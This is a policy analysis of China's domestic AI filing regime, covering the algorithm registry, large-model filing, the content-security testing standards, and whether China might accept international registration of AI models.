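# China's domestic AI filing regime and its position on international AI oversight

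## What filing means in China and what international registration could mean

China requires companies to put many of their AI products on record with the state. The procedure is called *beian* (备案), or "filing". It has covered recommendation algorithms since 2022 and generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators, since 2023. Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, counted 5,822 algorithms on the public lists in November 2025.

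Registers also appear in plans for overseeing AI across borders. In their Oxford statement, the Chinese and Western scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS, 2023) urged governments to make registration of advanced models mandatory. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) made a similar case for a single country, proposing simple registration as the first step towards understanding the models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead describes a path to an international agency that begins with national institutes testing frontier models and only later moves to monitoring and audits. Any agency that monitors models would still need to know which ones exist and who makes them.

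Such an agency would also need China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, concludes that an effective treaty must include both the United States and China. Kalak (2026), in *Sam Altman calls for “IAEA for AI” at global summit*, reported that the head of OpenAI called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at a summit in New Delhi. In May 2026 another OpenAI executive said that the company would support a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). It is unclear whether Beijing would accept registration by such a body. Years of filing at home may have made China readier for it, or Beijing may understand oversight only as something that a state does within its own borders.

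### The regulator and the standards committee

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs the filing systems for both algorithms and large models and wrote most of the rules behind them. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, notes that the CAC alone issued the drafts of the first two AI regulations, while other ministries, including the Ministry of Public Security, co-signed the final texts. Both regulations began with concerns about who creates online content and what content algorithms push to readers.

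National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes standards that fill in what the CAC's rules leave vague, but it does not license or punish companies. For example, according to Pi and colleagues, a 2025 national standard on the safety of generative AI services is now the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document on AI risks and the measures against them.

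### Filing, registration and licence

On paper, Chinese administrative law distinguishes notifying the state from asking its permission. Under the National People's Congress' *Administrative Licensing Law of the People's Republic of China* (2003), a licence (*xuke*, 许可) is the act by which an authority examines an application and then permits a particular activity. Only national laws, State Council regulations and decisions, local regulations and, for a year at most, provincial government rules can create a licensing requirement. A ministry or the CAC cannot create one through rules it issues on its own.

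The law also gives applicants rights. An authority normally has twenty days to decide on a licence, and if it refuses, it must explain why and tell the applicant of the right to seek administrative review or go to court. The amended text of 2019, the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国行政许可法*, adds that officials and outside reviewers may not disclose an applicant's trade secrets without consent, with exceptions that include national security.

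China has no general statute on administrative filing. Wang Youhai (2023), in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径*, a study of the practice and legal basis of filing, found filing duties in about 110 laws and 270 State Council regulations but no legal definition of the term. Wang defines filing as a duty to report an activity that people are already free to carry out, whereas a licence lifts a general prohibition for the successful applicant. In most filing that fits this definition, Wang says, officials check that the papers are complete and in the right form but do not investigate whether they are true. The Nanjing municipal government applied this idea strictly when it replaced some business approvals with filing. For the items that companies file separately, officials must process the papers on the spot and may not refuse them.

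China uses both licensing and filing for ordinary websites. Under the State Council's *互联网信息服务管理办法* (2000), its measures on internet information services, a site that charges users for information needs a licence, and the operator must present a business plan and security arrangements. A site that offers public information free of charge needs only a filing. Its owner submits the details online to the communications administration of the home province, which has twenty working days to record a complete file. Filing is more than reporting, however, because the same measures forbid anyone to run a site with neither a licence nor a filing. The Ministry of Information Industry's *非经营性互联网信息服务备案管理办法* (2005), the detailed rules for free sites, repeat the ban, so even a hobbyist cannot lawfully put a site online without a filing.

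Wang thinks that this kind of clause makes filing more like licensing. He argues that a filing is really a licence if officials examine the substance in advance and the activity cannot start until they answer, and that the state should abolish such a filing or convert it into a licence by law. The State Council General Office (2022) took a similar position in a notice to all levels of government, which said that an authority that requires approval in the name of filing, outside the official list of licences, is engaged in disguised licensing and must correct it. Pi and colleagues nonetheless describe AI filing as a form of pre-market approval.

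The law gives the CAC a reason to use the word "filing" rather than "licence", whatever its actual motives. The CAC cannot create a licence through its own rules, but about three fifths of the filing duties that central government bodies administer rest on ministry-level rules, according to figures Wang cites. Wang doubts that such rules are a sufficient basis, especially when filing must come before the activity. A company that files also lacks many of the protections a licence applicant has, since most filing rules provide no route of appeal.

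Registration (*dengji*, 登记) is the least precise of the Chinese terms. Across the legal system it can mean a licence, a confirmation of status or a bare record. In generative AI it means the lighter procedure for an application that calls a model already on file. Filing is more demanding, though an English reader may expect the reverse. It starts with a security self-assessment and ends with an official number. "International registration" uses the word in its ordinary English sense and covers any arrangement that records information about models or developers with a body outside the state, or shares it through one.

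### Four forms of international registration

That definition covers very different arrangements. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts proposals for new bodies into seven models by function, from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. The scale below is narrower and was made only for this comparison. It ranks registers by how much control a state gives up, based on who holds the information, who can check it and who can refuse approval. These points also distinguish a filing from a licence.

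| Form | Who holds the information | Who can check it | Who can say no to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared national lists | Each state, which chooses what to share | That state's own authorities | That state |
| State declarations | The state and an international body | The state's authorities; the body can only ask questions | The state |
| Checked declarations | The state and the international body | The body, through inspection or technical monitoring | The state; the body can report a breach |
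| International licensing | The state and the international body | The body | The body |

Countries could share lists without creating a new organisation with its own powers. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) examines registers of government AI systems, some of which already catalogue several jurisdictions in one framework. The most basic version would take China almost no work, because the CAC already publishes the name, category, developer and purpose of each algorithm on file. Translating those lists and sending them abroad would reveal no secrets.

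State declarations commit a government to reporting to someone else, in a format it does not control alone. The scientists' later meeting in Venice came close to proposing this. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes national AI safety authorities that would commit, through international agreements, to model registration and disclosures. Whether these would be shared lists or state declarations depends on who receives the disclosures.

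Checked declarations involve verification, which Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, defines as confirming that actors comply with the rules they have agreed to. The IAEA does this for nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* sets out a staged plan for AI that starts by comparing companies' publications with independent findings, moves to trials of remote monitoring, and ends with inspections of data centres to check that nobody has tampered with the monitoring features on the chips. This is probably the hardest step on the scale for a government that guards its data centres closely, because outsiders would examine the facilities as well as the paperwork.

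International licensing goes further than most of these proposals. The agency in the staged plan sets standards and monitors compliance, but the plan does not describe it as issuing permits. The Venice statement, reproduced in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, has developers demonstrate the safety of their systems to domestic authorities, though it also mentions making market access conditional on global standards. That condition would let other countries penalise a model they distrust without giving any international body a veto over it.

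The scale does not measure how much each record contains. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that national registries collect a model's architecture and size and the computing power and data used to train it. A shared list containing all of that could reveal more than an inspected declaration of only a model's name and owner. A Chinese offer to "register" models therefore means little until it is clear what information each record would contain.

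### The familiarity claim and the sovereignty claim

The case for optimism about an international register is that China is already used to filing. Chinese AI companies employ people to assemble filings, and the CAC has a portal, templates and local offices to receive them. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats registration of frontier models as part of the legal infrastructure a state needs to make and apply rules at all, and China has built much of it. The familiarity claim is that, if officials judge foreign proposals partly by what they know from home, an international register would seem inexpensive and normal to them. Sheehan provides some support for this claim, finding that Chinese regulators and scholars studied and adapted foreign ideas, including transparency requirements from New York City, while the first AI rules took shape.

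It is doubtful that domestic filing has built the habits an international register would need. Filing accustoms companies to reporting to their own government and the CAC to receiving reports, but an international register would require the Chinese state to report to others, which neither has had to do. Domestic filing would save some paperwork, but that benefit is small compared with the political difficulty of a treaty. It would be smaller still if the two registers required different information. Large-model filing asks for lists of blocked keywords, which would be of little use to a body concerned with computing power and dangerous capabilities.

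According to the sovereignty claim, filing is acceptable to Beijing because the state receives the reports. The state gets detailed technical information, shares only summaries with the public, and can use what it learns to punish violations or keep a product off the market. Under an international register, the state would itself be reporting to others, and China's diplomatic position is that each state decides how to govern digital technology on its own territory. If these premises are right, China's experience with filing gives no reason to expect it to consent to outside oversight. That experience might even make consent less likely, since a government with thorough files has more to hand over.

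This argument could apply to any large state, since they all dislike foreign inspectors. ICT4Peace's *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026) treats the pursuit of national AI infrastructure and separate rules as a general trend, not one specific to China. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents American legislation as groundwork for a global framework under US leadership. If Beijing rejected that framework, it might be objecting to US leadership rather than to registration. The sovereignty claim helps explain China's position only if China also avoids outside reporting in bodies that it helped to design.

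The two claims imply different evidence. If familiarity matters, the evidence should show domestic rules that collect information a foreign safety body could use, and a TC260 framework moving towards concepts that other countries share. It should also show Chinese experts proposing international registration based on the filing system, and officials eventually taking up the idea. The World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative, should have at least a modest reporting duty among its functions. If the sovereignty claim is right, the records should stay closed and centre on content. Experts' proposals for registration should be weaker or absent in texts closer to official policy, and the new organisation should offer members training and exchange without asking them to declare anything.

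Chemical weapons, nuclear material and company audits are harder tests of the sovereignty claim, because in those fields foreigners have asked to see Chinese sites or papers. If a strict version of the claim is right, China would have refused. If a weaker version is right, China could have agreed, but only where it gained something it could not get otherwise and kept some control over access, for example by having its own officials present or by deciding which documents left the country. The familiarity claim implies at most that access would have come more easily where Chinese authorities already kept good records of their own.

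Both claims can be true of different forms of registration. Familiarity with filing could be enough for China to accept shared lists, which require the state to give up little, while concern for sovereignty rules out international licensing. The claims would then conflict only over the two forms in between, declarations and checks on those declarations. If China refused to share even the lists that the CAC already publishes, that would be strong evidence against the familiarity claim. Chinese consent to inspection in another field would be evidence against the strict sovereignty claim, but how strong would depend on what China received in return.

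## The algorithm registry of 2022

China's first AI filing system grew out of concern over online content, centred on Toutiao, a news app whose software picked stories for each reader. The app had weakened the Communist Party's control over which stories reached the public. Sheehan traces the rules on recommendation algorithms to that problem and notes that the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in them. Regulators later took up other concerns. In 2020 a widely read magazine article described how delivery companies' scheduling software endangered couriers, and within a year regulators had drafted protections for them.

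### From guidelines to a public list

In September 2021 the CAC and eight other bodies issued the Guiding Opinions, a policy document on governing internet services' algorithms. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021), the document began a three-year campaign to build a supervision system and hold companies responsible for the security of their algorithms. Pi and colleagues trace the use of filing for algorithms to this document. They also cite a passage telling officials to severely punish violations discovered through filing, so the registry was meant for enforcement from the start.

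The Guiding Opinions were not binding. The duty to file came with the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions, which the CAC and three other ministries and agencies signed in December 2021 and which took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions define "recommendation" broadly, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The definition covers software that personalises or ranks content, filters search results, dispatches workers, or generates or synthesises content, so it included generative AI months before ChatGPT was released. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) reported that the filing website opened on the day the rules took effect.

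The CAC's first list, published on 12 August 2022, contained thirty algorithms. Some came from the country's most popular apps. Reuters' *China regulator says Alibaba, Tencent have submitted app algorithm details* (2022) named Taobao, WeChat, Meituan and Douyin. The law firm Linklaters, in *China's first batch of algorithm filings revealed*, counted 24 companies and observed that every algorithm served consumers.

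A second regulation soon widened the filing duty. The deep synthesis rules, in force since 10 January 2023, cover AI that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. (Technology companies preferred the term "deep synthesis" to "deepfakes" and persuaded the regulators to adopt it.) The rules require filings both from companies that offer such services to the public and from "technical supporters", which supply the underlying technology. This was a significant change for a register of internet services, because a technical supporter may have only business customers.

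### How a company files

Article 24 of the Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions applies to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities". An earlier CAC rule on security assessments explains these terms with a list that includes forums, chat groups, short videos, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). The list ends with a catch-all for any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to a particular action. *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, the first article in a series on AI compliance by the lawyers Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru, advises companies to read the test broadly, since almost any information service for the public could meet it. Pi and colleagues find that, in practice, the test covers all public-facing AI services in China, including those that foreign companies developed.

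According to the Guangzhou city government's guide for businesses, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, officials must approve a company's identifying details before it can enter anything about the algorithm. The company then supplies information about the algorithm and the product that uses it. The guide lists four main documents, which are a signed commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, a self-assessment report and the text that the company proposes to publish.

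| Part of the filing | What the company submits | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Business licence; identity papers of the legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm; proof of that person's employment; the company's website filing or licence | Company name |
| Algorithm | Name, category and purpose; data sources, model architecture and logic; risk controls; self-assessment report | Name, category, main purpose, filing number and a short description in plain language |
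| Product | How users reach the algorithm; monthly active users; controls over personalisation; protection of minors | Product name |

Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, examined screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that companies must name every dataset they used for training, whether open-source or self-built, and give its source. Companies must also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the government would gain direct access to the algorithms or their code, as some observers had assumed it would.

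The main part of the filing is a self-assessment report, which the company writes. The CAC provides seven templates for different kinds of algorithm. Pi and colleagues compared them and found that all seven require measures to reduce risk and protect users' rights, but the other requirements vary. For example, a company that recommends or ranks content must explain how it keeps that content diverse, while one that dispatches workers must evaluate the algorithm's decisions. Only the two generative AI templates, for service providers and technical supporters, cover both model security and data security, and they emphasise national security, misinformation and harmful output. None of the seven has a separate heading for dangerous capabilities or loss of control, the two subjects that would probably matter most to an international safety body.

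Once the file is complete, the authorities have thirty working days to issue a number and publish the entry. If papers are missing, they must refuse and explain why within the same period. A company that receives a number displays it on its website or app, with a link to the published information. It must report any change to the filed details within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing the service. A company that obtains a number with false papers can lose it and, in serious cases, pay a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

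The CAC keeps its powers over a service after the provider files. Article 27 separately requires the same providers to conduct a security assessment. Under Article 28, officials can carry out their own assessments, order corrections by a deadline and demand technical help and data from the company, including information it left out of its filing.

### The deadline in the rules and the demands of app stores

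Article 24 of the Provisions lets a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. If the company takes all ten and the authorities then take their full thirty, the service can run for eight weeks without a filing number. The only condition Article 25 states for receiving a number is that the papers are complete. On the text alone, this is close to filing in the strict sense.

App stores have made it harder to launch first and file later. Pi and colleagues report that some stores, following instructions from regulators, have removed apps that did not comply and now require a filing number before they list a new one. A company that reaches its users through those stores effectively needs the number before it can launch. Losing access to the stores would also hurt a large company far more than the maximum fine.

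Pi and colleagues go further and call filing pre-market approval, since they consider it illegal to deploy an algorithm without a filing number. That overstates the written rule on recommendation algorithms. In their own comparison of the two filing tracks, they also describe the review of an ordinary algorithm as a procedural check and reserve substantive review for large models, which officials test before launch. "Approval" describes the registry best where an app store or a local official insists on the number. Chinese scholars also disagree about the legal character of filing. In *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, a study of the duty to file, Liu Tianlong (2025) argues that the law should treat algorithm filing as an administrative fact, roughly an official act that does not itself alter anyone's rights. On that view, a missing number could not by itself make a service unlawful.

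### What the lists show

The public lists are thin. The copy of the first one, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）*, opens with the algorithm behind push notifications in NetEase's news app. The entry explains that the software uses a reader's past clicks and matching user tags to suggest news the reader may like. The longer descriptions that companies publish add little. Sheehan and Du quote the one for the "hot search" ranking on Weibo, a social media platform, which amounts to a formula:

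hot-search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Weibo did not publish how it measures any of these quantities or sets the coefficient. As Sheehan and Du remark, someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have more or less guessed the formula.

Pi and colleagues compiled the CAC's lists, which the agency publishes in batches as Word documents, with no tool for searching across them. In November 2025 the lists contained 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 entities. The CAC designed the register for news feeds and shopping apps, but generative AI services accounted for 67.3 per cent of the entries and technical support for generative AI for another 20 per cent. Few of these entries existed before mid-2023, when filings began to surge.

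About three quarters of the entities have filed only one algorithm. Tencent leads with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, SenseTime with 16 and Xiaobing, a former Microsoft project, with 14. Those five companies account for less than 2 per cent of all entries, although some are among China's largest technology companies. The number of filings is therefore a poor guide to a company's importance. DeepSeek, whose language model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, had only two. The first appeared in the June 2024 list, so a foreign reader could have learned the company's name seven months before its model drew that attention, but the entry would not have shown how capable its models were.

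The totals may also partly reflect subsidies rather than technical activity. Several local governments tie subsidies to successful filings, and Pi and colleagues cite a scheme in Shenzhen that pays up to one million yuan for each algorithm. These payments encourage compliance, but they also give companies a reason to file products they might otherwise have combined or left unfinished.

### The comparison with Britain

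The British government runs a register with almost the opposite design. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. The scheme started as a voluntary pilot in November 2021 and became mandatory for central government in February 2024. It had fewer than ten records in 2022 and about eighty by 2025. Each record has a short summary and a detailed section on matters such as the tool's data, model, human oversight and risks. The government publishes both parts on a searchable website.

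No regulator reviews these records, however, and a department that fails to register a tool can still use it. Pi and colleagues give the example of a police tool for assessing the risk of domestic abuse in Hampshire and the Thames Valley. Its record, published in 2022, lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise to complete an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the police had neither added the assessment nor recorded that the project was on hold, which Pi and colleagues learned from an Amnesty International report. A British reader can still learn far more from this outdated record than a Chinese reader can from any entry in the CAC's lists, but the CAC can demand corrections and punish a company that does not keep its file up to date.

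The comparison is imperfect because British departments report on themselves while Chinese companies report to a regulator. It still supports the main finding of Pi and colleagues, that researchers should not judge a register by transparency alone. A register can also control access to a market, help officials supervise and show how an industry is developing. Its functions depend on who must file, who checks the filings and what happens to those who fail to comply. Pi and colleagues do not assess whether either register works well. They studied rules, templates and published entries, which show how officials designed the two systems but reveal much less about how they handle filings.

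Their study also describes the Chinese registry as a base for later rules. The CAC first used it for recommendation algorithms and then extended it to generative AI. In 2025 it added the duty to label AI-generated content to the filing process, and that December it proposed filing for AI services that imitate human companions. This history suggests that the CAC could collect a few more facts about each model for any international scheme through a system that companies already use.

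### What an international register could use

The best evidence for the familiarity claim is the scale of the registry. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers what would happen if AI progress no longer depended on ever larger training runs. More companies might then reach the frontier, and governments that watch only a handful of big developers could lose track. Caputo suggests that China may be the best prepared for this, because the registry implies that its government believes it can track and evaluate huge numbers of algorithms. This is evidence of the government's confidence, but outsiders can see only the tracking. The thousands of numbered entries show that the CAC can collect and process files, but not that anyone has evaluated the algorithms.

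Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, see the registry as part of a wider overlap between China and other countries. They survey AI rules and find that China, like the European Union, regulates how developers build AI systems and, like the United States and Britain, leaves much of the work to the regulators of particular sectors. They conclude that these countries may have more regulatory ground in common than people in the West have appreciated. If so, their officials could at least discuss a shared form without first agreeing on why a government would want one.

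Yet Hadfield and Clark also identify a difference that limits what China could share. Chinese law requires private companies to maintain a Communist Party organisation, which gives the party-state a direct view of their work. A Chinese official who doubts a filing can therefore use this access, as well as the inspection powers in the Provisions, to find out what a company is doing. A foreign body would have only the filing. The registry may be adequate in China partly because of this access, which no treaty would extend to outsiders.

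Officials may also be unable to verify what companies tell them. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms at a meeting with the CAC. That was in the registry's early days, and the CAC has since gained years of practice. But Pi and colleagues were still unsure in 2026 whether the authorities could fully check such detailed submissions. A Chinese legal study from 2025, *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, finds that the filing authorities do not fully carry out their duties and that the rules for supervision are incomplete. It recommends random inspections and closer attention to companies with poor compliance records.

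Sheehan and Du argue against dismissing the registry on these grounds. Before it existed, officials did not know what information they lacked, and even a crude file can help them work out what to ask for next. China's early attempts to control the internet also looked clumsy, but the government tightened them as it learned, and it could do the same with algorithms. An international register could start with equally modest records, but its staff would need some power to ask further questions, which the CAC has had from the beginning.

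The registry's coverage is a more basic problem. The Provisions apply to internet services within mainland China, and the duty to file depends on a service's potential influence on the public. A model that a laboratory uses only for its own research, or offers only to customers abroad, can fall outside them. Under Article 23, officials grade services by criteria that include their influence on opinion, number of users and the importance of their data, but the article lists neither computing power nor dangerous capabilities. The filing does record a model's architecture and data sources, which would also interest a foreign safety body. But one company may file several algorithms that rely on the same model, so even a complete set of entries would not be a list of Chinese models.

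The detailed information in the files also stays with the CAC. Article 29 requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential and forbids them to pass such material to others illegally. It does not rule out lawful sharing with a foreign body, but the Provisions set out no procedure for it, and China's data laws impose further limits. Sharing is a problem even within the Chinese government, and the 2025 legal study recommends a new mechanism to let different agencies use the information companies have filed. This fits the sovereignty claim better, although a regulator that holds commercial secrets would also be expected to keep its files closed.

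The registry could contribute to three of the four forms of international registration. It could feed shared national lists almost immediately, though the lists would be more useful if the CAC made them searchable and marked which entries use the same model. It could also supply part of a state declaration, including the developer's identity and the model's architecture and data sources, but Beijing would have to agree to release details it now withholds and to collect others, such as computing power, that the filing does not cover. For checked declarations, inspectors could compare a company's filing with what they found, but they would also need the right to enter sites and test models, which the registry does not give them. The registry could not contribute to international licensing, because only Chinese authorities can grant or cancel a filing number.

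## The 2023 generative AI measures and the filing of large models

For the algorithm registry, officials mostly check paperwork. When chatbots reached the Chinese public in 2023, the CAC added a second, more demanding procedure called large-model filing, in which officials try out a product before its launch. Many plans for international oversight call for governments to test advanced AI before release, and large-model filing is probably the closest China comes to doing so. The procedure grew out of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, although the Measures do not mention it. The CAC and six other central bodies issued the Measures on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August.

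### Which services the Measures cover

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. A company that offers its model through a programming interface also counts as a provider. Article 2 excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) describes the excluded activities as research and internal applications.

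The CAC's first draft, published on 11 April 2023, covered anyone who developed or used generative AI products to serve the public. PwC's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) notes that the final text drops the word "develops". Pi (2024), in *Missing Value Chain in Generative AI Governance*, interprets the exemption as a sign of China's commitment to promoting AI research and innovation.

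The exclusion matters a great deal for international registration, because proposals for international oversight mostly focus on powerful models before release, when even the developer may not know what they can do. Under the Measures, a Chinese company could train such a model and use it internally for years, or sell access only to customers abroad, without filing anything. Developers who publish a model for others to download may also be exempt. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, summarises an article in *Science* in which Chinese legal and industry experts say the country's rules exempt scientific research and the open release of models. They recommend more caution with frontier models, because people could misuse open ones in extremely harmful ways.

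One newer set of rules does apply to AI research and development. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, universities, research institutes and companies that develop AI have had to set up ethics committees since March 2026. Outside experts must also review three kinds of high-risk project: systems that combine people and machines, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems in safety-critical settings. Reviewers consider whether a system is controllable, which is much closer to the concerns of a foreign safety body than anything in the Measures. A large language model could need expert review because it can influence public opinion, but none of the three categories depends on computing power or on dangerous capabilities in general.

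### From the April draft to the final text

Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. It also bans the promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, as well as false and harmful information. Providers must take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms and choose training data, and they must respect intellectual property and privacy. Article 9 gives a provider the legal responsibility of a content producer, so the company answers for its chatbot's output much as a publisher would. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

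The draft was stricter. Han Kun's article-by-article comparison of the two texts shows how many guarantees the CAC gave up in three months.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Generated content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that the data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
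| Banned output | Providers retrain the model within three months so that it does not produce the same content again | Providers correct the model, with no deadline |
| Users | Users must give their real identity | Registered users sign a service agreement |
| Assessment and filing | Every public service, before launch | Services with public opinion properties or social mobilisation capacity, with no stated time |
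| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases, and suspension or closure | No separate fine; warnings, orders to correct and suspension |

The draft required companies to guarantee results on accuracy, training data and banned output, but the final text only requires them to make an effort. No developer could have guaranteed that a language model would always be accurate, so every provider would have violated the draft rules. The Library of Congress' *China* (2023) notes that the final text no longer holds providers responsible for the legality of their training data, though Article 7 still requires them to use data and base models from lawful sources.

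The change to the assessment and filing rules mattered most for what came later. The draft required providers to apply to the CAC for a security assessment and file their algorithms before they served the public. Article 17 of the final text applies only to services that meet the public opinion test. Their providers must carry out a security assessment under existing state rules and file their algorithms under the 2022 Provisions, which allow filing up to ten working days after launch. In practice, the government kept control before launch, although the text alone could suggest otherwise. For example, Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot fully to the public in September 2023, after what Pi describes as a filing application and government approval.

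Two other articles are relevant to relations with foreign regulators. Article 6 encourages, but does not require, participation in making international rules for generative AI, which at least shows that the CAC did not regard the subject as purely domestic. Under the same article, cooperation is to be on an equal and mutually beneficial footing. Article 19 lets Chinese authorities require providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Officials and outside bodies involved in an assessment must keep what they learn confidential.

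### How a chatbot gets on file

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, describes the filing procedure in detail. It draws on official documents and on interviews, held between April and June 2024, with several Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the procedure. The lawyers contradicted each other on some points and agreed that the process kept changing, so parts of the account may now be out of date.

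A company that wants to open a new chatbot to the public begins with the ordinary algorithm filing, which the lawyers regarded as largely a formality. The process ends there for many products, but a chatbot for the general public has to go through a second stage. The lawyers disagreed about whether the company applies for that stage itself or waits for the CAC to ask.

For large-model filing, the company then prepares a much thicker file with five main attachments:

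- a security self-assessment report
- the service agreement that users will accept
- the rules its staff followed when labelling training data
- a list of blocked keywords
- a set of test questions.

The company has to run its own tests on the model before it submits these papers. It also creates accounts for the provincial office of the CAC so that officials can test the chatbot before its public release. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other institutions, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones. Practice may also vary by province, since some offices reportedly tested models and others only forwarded the documents to Beijing. The CAC does not publish its test questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus mainly on content security.

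If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, which can take several rounds. One lawyer remarked that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change the model and try again, but some companies may be stuck in this cycle for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings. Once the chatbot passes, the provincial office announces it on the messaging app WeChat, and the CAC later adds it to a national list that is separate from the algorithm registry. Officials seem to stay in touch with the provider after launch, as they do with social media platforms.

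Later research supports the main points of this account. Pi and colleagues describe a mix of online submission, meetings with local CAC offices and repeated testing, and they find no explicit legal basis for the offline part. A lawyer had told Bit Wise much the same two years earlier: "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

A company that builds its product on a model already on file can register the application with the local regulator instead of completing the full procedure, usually without a substantive review beforehand. This route eases a problem that Pi identified in the Measures. The deep synthesis rules had distinguished companies that supply a model from those that use it in a product, but the Measures call them all "providers" and give them the same duties. A small company that rents a model cannot address discrimination in the model's training data,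 because it has never seen that data. Registration lets regulators rely on the earlier filing for the underlying model.

### What the tests look for

Companies now prepare their tests under a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the standard's requirements for training data, models and services, and states that the standard supports filing and registration. TC260 based it on a technical document from February 2024. Some companies that must pass the tests, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to write them. The "T" in the number marks a recommended standard. Legal 500 explains that such standards are not legally enforceable in themselves, but that regulators and companies widely use them to judge compliance.

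The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups. It requires a company to have at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions, and for some risks it also sets a minimum number of keywords and questions. The table shows the total of these per-risk minimums for each group.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum keywords | Minimum test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | 1,600 | 400 |
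| Discrimination | 9 | 900 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets | 5 | none set | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation | 7 | none set | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | none set | 40 |
| All groups | 31 | 2,500 | 1,130 |

The company can divide the remaining 7,500 keywords and 870 questions as it likes. It must update the keywords at least weekly and the questions at least monthly, presumably because new sensitive subjects keep appearing.

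To test the chatbot, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and check the answers by hand. They also use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, which is a fairly lenient pass mark.

The refusal tests are stricter. The company compiles at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, and assessors try at least 300 of each. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The questions it should answer cover subjects including China's political system, history, beliefs and "heroic martyrs". A developer therefore cannot easily pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China, and has to make it give acceptable answers on these subjects, which is harder than blocking keywords.

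The standard also covers training data. A company may not use a data source if more than 5 per cent of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. After filtering, assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type of data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. A software check of a tenth of the data must find at least 98 per cent acceptable. The 5 per cent limit on sources and the 90 per cent pass mark for answers are in the main text of the standard. The other figures, including the refusal rates and the sizes of the question banks, come from an appendix of reference methods, so officials may have more freedom to vary them.

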